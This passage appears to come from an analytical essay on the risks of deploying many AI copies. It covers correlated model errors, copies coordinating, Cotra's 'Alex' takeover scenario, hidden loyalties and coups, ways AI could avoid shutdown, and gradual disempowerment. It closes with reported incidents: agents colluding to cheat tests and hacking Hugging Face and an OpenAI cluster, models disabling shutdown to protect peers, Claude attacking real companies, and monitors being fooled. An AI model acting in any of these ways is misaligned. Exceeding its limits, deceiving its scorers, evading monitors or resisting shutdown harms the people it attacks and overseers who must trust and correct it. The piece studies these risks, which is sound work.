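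Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

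Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If the firms' ratings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the rating, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been weak candidates, but a capable applicant whom the models misjudged would have had no other firm to apply to.

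Copies of the same model make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. By a standard formula, n agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than 1.5. A company that has copies check each other's forecasts therefore gets very little extra protection from adding more copies.

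Software shows the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Letting five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

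*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) explains why one developer's model may be a weak check on another's. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The table applies this formula to two hypothetical error rates.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation of errors | Both accept the same false claim |
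|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages from one of their tests on 15 models, for pairs from the same family and from different families respectively. In this example, making both models more accurate helps more than choosing them from different families. In that test, using models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and it raised them slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements.

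A buyer can do somewhat better by measuring how much models differ from each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested whether two models' answers compress better together than separately, which suggests that the models produce text in similar ways. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Five truly independent models would bring a much larger improvement.

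*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, people also make the same mistake, so the 33% baseline makes models look more alike than they are. This is a fair criticism of the 60% figure, but Tieman and Markou allow for tempting answers in their calculation and still find that similar models share more errors. Whatever the cause of a shared error, a hospital gains little from a second opinion that repeats the first model's mistake.

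All these tests use the same questions for every model. But a copy that restocks medicines and a copy that approves loans rarely see the same input, so a shared weakness need not make them fail at the same time. The weakness causes a joint failure when something affects many copies at once, such as an update, an attack or a crisis.

### Failing together and acting together

If a thousand copies of a model misread the same document, they fail together without pursuing any goal. To act together against people, as Karnofsky fears, they would need a common aim that overrides their instructions, a way to coordinate, and enough access to do damage.

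One reason to expect copies of a model to act together is that they have the same weights, so if training has given the model a hidden goal, every copy has it. The copies may not need to communicate, since each could work out what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. A public event could serve as their signal to begin.

Game theorists study this kind of reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. But if a player believes the other will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because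 one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, apparently because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but defected again at higher similarity, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Cooperation was much harder with more than two players, which makes a conspiracy of millions seem less likely.

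The case against expecting copies of one model to share goals is that they can have different instructions, information and work. A copy negotiating for a buyer and another negotiating for the seller aim for different prices. Each has access only to its own conversation, and neither can normally contact the other. If instructions determine what a copy pursues, shared weights give copies similar skills without giving them similar goals.

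In experiments, instructions changed how models treated a supposed copy of themselves. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could keep up to 10 points a round or contribute them to a shared pot. They told some players, falsely, that their opponent was the same model. Being told this made GPT-4o contribute about 2 points a round less when both players had instructions to favour the common good, and about 3 points more when both had instructions to maximise their own score. The effects mostly shrank when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, so they are weak evidence of stable loyalty between copies.

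An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is more worrying because nobody had designed it as a test of cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other discovered a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat on their tests. About 95% were copies of one research model. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others.

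These agents had similar tasks and all stood to gain from fooling the same scoring system, so they are a poor guide to what copies with opposing employers would do. OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate in certain cases, though they sometimes ignored each other's requests or overwrote each other's work. But the incident shows that separate conversations and a lack of permission may not stop copies from communicating. Copies that share a goal and can find a channel can organise themselves in large numbers.

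### Would rival AI systems keep each other in check?

One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so no single system could defeat everyone else. He replies on Cold Takes that this balance of power doesn't help if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against humans. The relevant comparison is then between the number and resources of all AI systems together and those of humanity.

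The reply works only if most of the powerful systems would take the same side. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance of producing a model that would turn against people. If these chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model turns, but only a 1 in 10 billion chance that all ten do, so people would very probably have loyal systems to help them. If instead a single flaw in a shared training method determines whether all the models turn, there is a 10% chance that all ten do, leaving no loyal system.

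The evidence on which case is closer to the truth is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models cooperated in 69–72% of their choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Developers evidently give their models different dispositions, and even one developer's models can differ widely. On the other hand, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers, sometimes acted to protect another model against its users' wishes, for example by disabling a shutdown process. This weakens the assumption that rival systems would report each other, although protecting another model in a test is very different from joining a revolt.

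Loyal systems might also fail to prevent a disaster. If spreading an engineered disease is easier than stopping one, a single hostile system could do enormous harm even with nine loyal systems working against it. A balance of power therefore protects people better against a slow takeover, which loyal systems have time to expose, than against a sudden attack.

### The case for having few models

Relying on a small number of models also has advantages for safety. If regulators can spend $100 million a year on testing, they can spend $10 million on each of ten models but only $100,000 on each of a thousand. When a model fails, investigators can give a copy the same input thousands of times to find out why, which they couldn't do with a human employee. Once the developer has a correction, it can update every copy, as a robotaxi company updates its fleet.

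Fewer developers may also mean less pressure to cut corners, since adding rivals usually raised the risk in the race models. And if most copies run in a few data centres, people know where to find them. Karnofsky grants that people could attack or shut down those sites if the danger became obvious, so the hostile systems in his scenario first try to acquire property of their own. It is harder to say whether a shutdown would work once institutions depend on the copies.

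These advantages are greatest for faults that testing can find, but concentration makes the failure larger when testing misses a fault. A hospital or ministry can reduce that danger by keeping a second developer's model ready, or by leaving some copies on the previous version after an update. A second model should protect well against an outage or a bad update, because the two developers release their software separately. The evidence on shared errors suggests that it would protect less well against bad judgement.

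### Who commands the copies

Copies that obey perfectly can be dangerous too, if only a few people give the orders. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, resign or leak a plan. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this restraint, and identifies three ways in which it would make a coup easier:

- A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
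- A developer's chief executive could order AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successors. Customers, including the armed forces, would install the copies without knowing.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

The danger of a coup doesn't depend on misalignment. A developer that learned to make its models pursue exactly the goals it chose would prevent Karnofsky's scenario but make a hidden loyalty easier to create. If the models were secretly misaligned, the coup might succeed at first, but its leader would then lose power to them.

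Forethought acknowledges that all three routes require AI far more capable than existed in April 2025. The first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely, and officials would presumably examine military systems with care. But somebody could create a loyal army without an obvious plot. In one Forethought scenario, a country in crisis rushes to buy robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

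Having few developers is a bigger drawback for preventing coups than for detecting faults. One national project may be easier to test than ten companies, but its leaders would have no rivals with comparable systems. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, military purchases from several providers, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

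Models could add a further safeguard by refusing to help with a coup, as some soldiers would. Developers would have to build in a limit that a commander can't remove, and in 2026 the Pentagon fought to keep such limits out of its contracts. Its preferred wording, "all lawful uses", would still exclude a coup. But a model that has to obey every lawful order also needs a way to recognise an unlawful one when the person giving it insists it is legal.

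## Does wide deployment make loss of control likely?

A fault or hidden loyalty that millions of copies of a model share can do great harm only if the copies have access to things that matter. By late 2026, companies and governments were granting that access for ordinary reasons. Stix and colleagues argue that if this continues, most paths end in loss of control.

### From wider access to loss of control

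Their argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities keep rising, including those that a system would need to escape control.
2. Companies and governments gain by giving AI systems more affordances, more permissions and more important work, so they keep doing it.
3. Society therefore reaches a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access that one failure could cause loss of control.
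4. Some system eventually fails, through misalignment or through a "pure malfunction", in which it stops working as intended without having acquired a wrong goal.
5. Most paths from a state of vulnerability therefore end in loss of control.

There is fairly good evidence that AI capabilities are rising and that there is pressure to give AI systems wider access, though most firms had yet to hand over important decisions to them by late 2026. Strict limits on access would delay a state of vulnerability but might not prevent it. A capable enough system could also gain access that nobody meant to give it, for example by exploiting a security flaw.

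Pure malfunctions are hard to rule out because nobody knows where to look for them. When users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models could respond by explaining the word "distribute". They processed the string as a single token, which had almost never appeared in their training data. The fault was harmless, but no tester would have thought to check for it.

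In a state of vulnerability, society stays safe only if no AI system ever fails dangerously while in service. Stix and colleagues think it very unlikely that every system will avoid such a failure, and add that nobody could prove in advance that they all will. If nothing has gone wrong so far, the safeguards may be working, or a failure may not have happened yet. Any change in a system's abilities, job or access raises the question of its safety again, so they call every deployment "a roll of the dice".

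This is better as advice for planning than as an estimate of what will happen. Stix and colleagues give no probability, and we can't work one out by counting the paths that end badly. For example, a pedestrian crossing a road might be hit by a car, a bus or a bicycle, or might cross safely. Three of those four outcomes are bad, but most pedestrians cross safely.

### How a yearly risk adds up

A small risk can become a large one if people face it often enough. If the chance of losing control is 1% a year, the chance of it happening within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Hellman makes the same kind of calculation for nuclear war in *Rethinking National Security*. At 1 in 500 a year, the risk over an 80-year lifetime is close to the 1 in 6 odds of Russian roulette.

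If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays under 2% however long people wait, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never passes 2. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a general formula. If each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the last, all future years together carry as much risk as 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 1%.

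| Change in the yearly risk | Equivalent years at 1% | Risk over a century | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% a year | No limit | 82% | 100% |
| Stays the same | No limit | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 100 | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Halves every year | 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The conclusion that most paths end in loss of control therefore depends on whether the risk falls, and how fast. A fall of 1% a year would be too slow to make loss of control unlikely.

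Several recent papers model what could raise or lower the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard accumulates for as long as the model exists. Safety research lowers both hazards, and what researchers learn now also helps protect people from later models.

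*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If capabilities and deployment stood still, an annual risk that began at 1% and shrank at that rate would total about 1.6% over all time. But if a year's growth in capability and access multiplied the hazard by 2.8, it would cancel the effect of that year's research, and the annual risk would stay at 1%.

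Slower development doesn't automatically reduce the risk of losing control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that it means more months at each level of capability, which adds state hazard (the risk that builds up over time at a given level) and leaves step hazard (the risk of moving to a new level) unchanged. A delay reduces the total risk only if researchers learn enough in that time to outweigh the added state hazard.

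We can't determine from these models how fast the real risk will fall. The 36% figure comes from fitting the model to a judgement about risk, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. Past experience is as weak a guide here as it is to joint failures. At Hellman's figure of 1 in 500 a year, the world would still have had an 85% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the eight decades since 1945. If *Agreements Have a Clock* is roughly right that three quarters of the danger from AI falls in the last three months of a full-speed "takeoff", years of trouble-free deployment beforehand would be weak evidence of safety, perhaps weaker than the nuclear record.

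Other technologies give some grounds for hope. Flying became much safer as investigators studied crashes and airlines corrected the causes. Developers can learn from AI failures in the same way, as long as people survive those failures and can still correct the causes.

### When a malfunction becomes a catastrophe

Most malfunctions never come close to loss of control. When a coding agent deletes a database, its owner restores a backup or loses the data, and the damage spreads no further. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A hospital that loses control of its stock may still get emergency supplies from the health ministry.

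The risk from wide deployment depends on how often a malfunction escalates. Suppose AI systems have 1,000 serious malfunctions a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to loss of control. The yearly risk is then about 1%. If ten times as many copies do the same kinds of work and malfunctions rise in proportion, the risk rises to 9.5%. To bring it back to 1%, developers would have to make malfunctions ten times rarer, or institutions would have to get ten times better at containing them.

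Stix and colleagues reply that escalation is much more likely in some jobs than in others. They are most concerned about complex systems, such as critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research, where one failure can cause others faster than people can intervene. They would keep AI out of a few roles, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

Ordinary software has already contributed to such a cascade. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't notice that power lines were failing. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Engineers restored most of the supply within about two days.

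The blackout supports the reply, but it also shows why a cascade may not be permanent. Nothing was working against the engineers. A pure malfunction in a widely used AI system could cause enormous damage and take months to repair, but the system would not resist the repair. Permanent loss of control therefore seems to require either misalignment or damage too great for people to recover from.

### Alex, a thought experiment

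In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) describes a scenario in which misalignment stays hidden until a developer has deployed a great many copies of a model. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. People rate its work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high ratings.

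Cotra makes three assumptions:

- Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and doesn't stop before Alex becomes dangerous.
- This method of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself.
- Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

In the laboratory, Alex becomes good at planning and learns a lot about its own training. It earns the highest ratings by deceiving human judges only when they won't notice, as in Karnofsky's argument. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". In Magma's tests, Alex appears helpful and well-behaved.

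Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which design chips, write software and run experiments. Their work pays for more copies and makes each one cheaper to run. Soon the copies do research faster than people can follow. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

At this point oversight becomes much weaker, even though nobody has decided to give it up. In the laboratory, researchers could read a piece of code and rate it. Now they cannot judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory should make, so they rate the copies on broad results, such as whether profits are rising. A copy that convincingly falsifies the accounts gets the same rating as one that earns a profit.

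As the copies become more powerful, the best strategy for earning high ratings changes from pleasing the people who give them to taking permanent control of the ratings. Cotra expects a similar result if training has given Alex some other goal, because people could interfere with that goal for as long as they remained in charge. In her story, the takeover happens because Alex applies what it learned in the laboratory to a world in which people have less control, not because training failed.

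Warning signs might not keep Magma from losing control. If it caught a copy of Alex trying to get around its security, the obvious response would be to penalise that behaviour in training. This would discourage attempts that people could detect and punish, but not one that succeeded before they could respond. Magma would see fewer incidents and might reasonably conclude that Alex had become safer.

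Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, but she isn't confident even of that. She also doesn't expect events to follow the story, and thinks it more likely that progress will be slower, that many specialised models will share the work, and that developers will train each model partly on the experience of earlier ones. Earlier models nearly as capable as Alex might help people supervise it, although she doubts this would be easy to arrange.

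Developers in 2026 don't closely match this scenario, since they have delayed models over safety concerns and OpenAI's researchers still intervene in most of their agents' longer tasks. But the agents already run for more hours than the researchers work, which puts pressure on the researchers to judge results instead of individual steps.

The least certain part of Cotra's scenario is whether training would make Alex deceptive. Some researchers think honesty is a simpler strategy than constantly calculating when to deceive, so training may produce an honest model even if deception would sometimes get slightly more reward. Cotra finds their arguments unconvincing. If these researchers are right, deploying millions of copies of Alex would weaken oversight without leading to a takeover.

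### Could people switch the copies off?

Most copies of frontier models run in large data centres, and people can cut the power to those buildings. The 480,000 or so H100 chips that OpenAI was using to run models in 2025 could draw up to 336 megawatts, about as much as 280,000 American homes use on average. A company can't easily hide that much equipment or keep it running without electricity and cooling.

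On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives examples of how a large population of hostile AI systems might avoid shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into providing a safe place to run, which those people would own on paper. They might falsify records so that a company thought its servers were doing ordinary work. If they already operated weapons, they might defend a site or bargain with a government to protect it. Even if the authorities found the site, they might be unsure how dangerous it was and hesitate to attack.

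Epoch AI's median estimate is that those 480,000 chips could do the work of 7 million people. At that rate, 10,000 human-equivalent workers would need about 700 chips and half a megawatt, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A million would need nearly 70,000 chips and 48 megawatts, which would be much harder to conceal. Hidden copies could therefore cause serious trouble at 2025 levels of efficiency, but a hidden workforce large enough to rival humanity's would be implausible.

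This protection weakens as models need fewer chips to run. If the number of chips needed for the same work fell ninefold a year, running the equivalent of a million human workers would take about 850 chips after two years. Cutting the power to known data centres also doesn't stop copies running elsewhere, and anyone who has stolen a model's weights can run it on other chips.

A shutdown can also be physically easy but too disruptive to order. While institutions could still manage without AI, the evidence of danger would probably be weak. By the time the evidence was strong, hospitals and government offices might no longer have the staff to replace the AI copies. Karnofsky compares the problem to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. Cotra adds that a developer with rivals would hesitate to withdraw a model indefinitely, since someone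 else might then deploy a similar or more dangerous one.

### Losing control without a malfunction

Being able to shut down AI systems does little good if nobody with that power has a reason to use it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system broke down, disobeyed or sought power.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI could do nearly all the work for less, companies and governments would have much less reason to look after the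 people they no longer needed.

Suppose a country's yearly income is $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to owners of property and companies. If AI replaces five sixths of the labour and total income stays the same, workers get $10 and owners get $90. The government could tax the owners and give the money to everyone else. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

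They expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment can change what people believe and want. An AI-run police force can stop protests that human officers might have joined. A company or country that refused to replace people might lose to one that replaced them, so good intentions would not necessarily stop the process.

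If people lost control, they might remain rich but have little say in how the world develops, and economic growth could hide that loss for a long time. In a more severe case, they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

Dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people have always delegated decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the people in charge. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose that influence and can't realistically regain it. A country whose tax office ran entirely on AI would still be in control if its parliament could change the tax law and the office had to obey.

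Tom Davidson makes the sharpest criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Most of humanity might lose its influence, but a small group would gain enormous power. Davidson sees no good explanation of how that group would also lose control unless the AI systems were misaligned. Aligned AI advisers would warn its members truthfully, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

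Legal ownership may protect people less than it appears to. British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but somebody who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. But English kings lost most of their power through civil war and revolution, so the monarchy is a poor example of a slow loss of control that nobody resists.

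Jedlička (2026) focuses on resistance in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that accounts of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that makes them better. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government controls companies' use of AI more tightly. This makes a worldwide, permanent loss of influence less likely.

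History is only partly reassuring. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and striking workers have less leverage if AI can replace them. He also expects some people to depend on the AI industry for their living and to defend it against those who have lost their jobs, so resistance could lead to violent conflict instead of better rules.

Davidson argues that a gradual process at least gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. That seems right for the early stages, when voters and workers still have influence. But the later they respond, the less influence they have left. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people as well today as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If institutions don't, people may already have fewer ways to correct them than the original argument expects.

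### Would fewer copies be safer?

Running fewer copies of AI systems would reduce dependence on AI and leave more people in jobs from which they could take back control. Karnofsky doubts this would prevent a takeover, because an escaped system could multiply on the unused computers. On Cold Takes, he quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with so much unused computing power as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Where AI is already widespread, an escaped system would have to compete for computing power with the copies already running.

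Wide deployment leaves fewer spare chips for an escaped AI system to copy itself onto. If the world has enough chips for 100 million copies and runs 1 million, an escaped system could in principle make 99 million hostile copies. If the world already runs 90 million, only 10 million more would fit. But this makes wide deployment safer only if the 90 million are trustworthy. If they share the hostile system's goals, they don't need to escape or multiply, because people have already given them the chips and much of the access they need.

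Unused computing power is also easier to protect than Karnofsky's argument may suggest. Owners can switch off idle chips or check who rents them, and companies would buy fewer chips if they expected to run fewer AI copies. His argument is strongest against a policy that limits AI use but lets the number of poorly secured chips keep growing.

Wide release could also improve safety, because customers find faults that developers miss. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million tasks. A developer that tests it on 100,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing the mistake. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, the mistake will happen about ten times a day. Early accidents would also involve weaker models, so they would probably do less damage than later ones, and they might persuade governments to act.

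A developer might keep a model from the public but still run millions of copies inside the company to build a stronger one. Outsiders would then have no chance to find the withheld model's faults. Stix and colleagues count AI research among the most dangerous uses of AI, so this internal use could be worse than releasing the model to customers with limited permissions.

Customers are good at finding only some kinds of fault, which weakens the case for release. Cotra expects developers to correct the everyday failures that users notice, such as offensive answers or deleted files, and end up with a model that looks safe. A fault that appears only when copies of the model have a real chance of taking control would not show up in ordinary use, and researchers can't safely give them that chance as a test. Third parties would also bear much of the harm from early accidents, and Karnofsky expects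 scattered incidents that don't stop people from using AI.

A developer can get much of the benefit by releasing a model in stages. If it first released the model to 1% of its customers, they would give it 100,000 tasks a day and encounter the one-in-a-million mistake after about ten days on average. The developer could then correct the mistake before the other 99% encountered it. A small release would be much less useful against faults that appear only when very many copies run at once, like the backlog of requests that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

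## What AI agents have done so far

Premise 4 is that AI systems fail often and badly enough to matter. By December 2026, developers and outside researchers had published detailed accounts of agents doing things nobody had authorised. Most describe tests inside AI companies, so they are better evidence that agents misbehave than of how often they do so in real work.

### METR's assessment of four developers

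METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covers February 16 to March 16, 2026.

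According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

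The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost at once. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

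METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue it still updates, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

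These findings depend on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider very relevant. Nearly half the incidents in the catalogue come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, which probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than any special tendency of Claude to misbehave.

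### The Hugging Face incident

Less than four months after METR's assessment period, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. On July 7, OpenAI began testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

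ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents made contact with each other and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the exercises were scored.

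According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services but does not name them. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found that the agents had not tampered with the software it distributes. Hugging Face also found no bulk copying of databases from the machines it examined, though Dubach points out that this doesn't prove nothing was taken.

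The attack ended partly by chance. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests that day. OpenAI connected the tests to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

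OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the security team made repairs without knowing about the messages. Testing resumed three days later.

The agents gained nothing from this. Many had already found the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

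Wijk and colleagues' account is independent but limited. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, including Cotra, who had written the story of Alex four years earlier. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI could remove private information from what they published. Their assignment covered events only through July 13, so it left out the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster. They couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them.

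### Numbers, test design and training

The number of agents made the July attack worse. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time, partly because some agents risked their own success for the others. The agents also influenced each other. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another wrote "GO".

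This supports premise 3, since many copies of one model did more damage together than one copy probably could have. But most of the tens of thousands of agents running that model never took part, and a few that found the group refused to help because they considered the attack unethical.

The design of the test also mattered a great deal. Its 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. OpenAI was running the models without many of the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these exercises. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

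Neither safeguard would have removed the tendency, which seems to have come partly from training. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then rewarded them. Karnofsky and Cotra had predicted a similar process. But the agents' aims were much narrower than Alex's. Some falsified small parts of their own records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to fool the automatic scoring system, not people.

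Evidence that commercial pressure caused the incident is weak. Competition gives developers reason to test models in bulk and to restart quickly after a fault, but neither account gives competition as the reason OpenAI resumed testing so soon.

### Claude's attacks on real organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

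Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst harm. They attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and entered a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. It then used stolen passwords to enter a security company's systems. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

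Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. It changed its view in September and now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless about possible harm. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for an unsupervised agent.

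The second investigation also found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate all four incidents.

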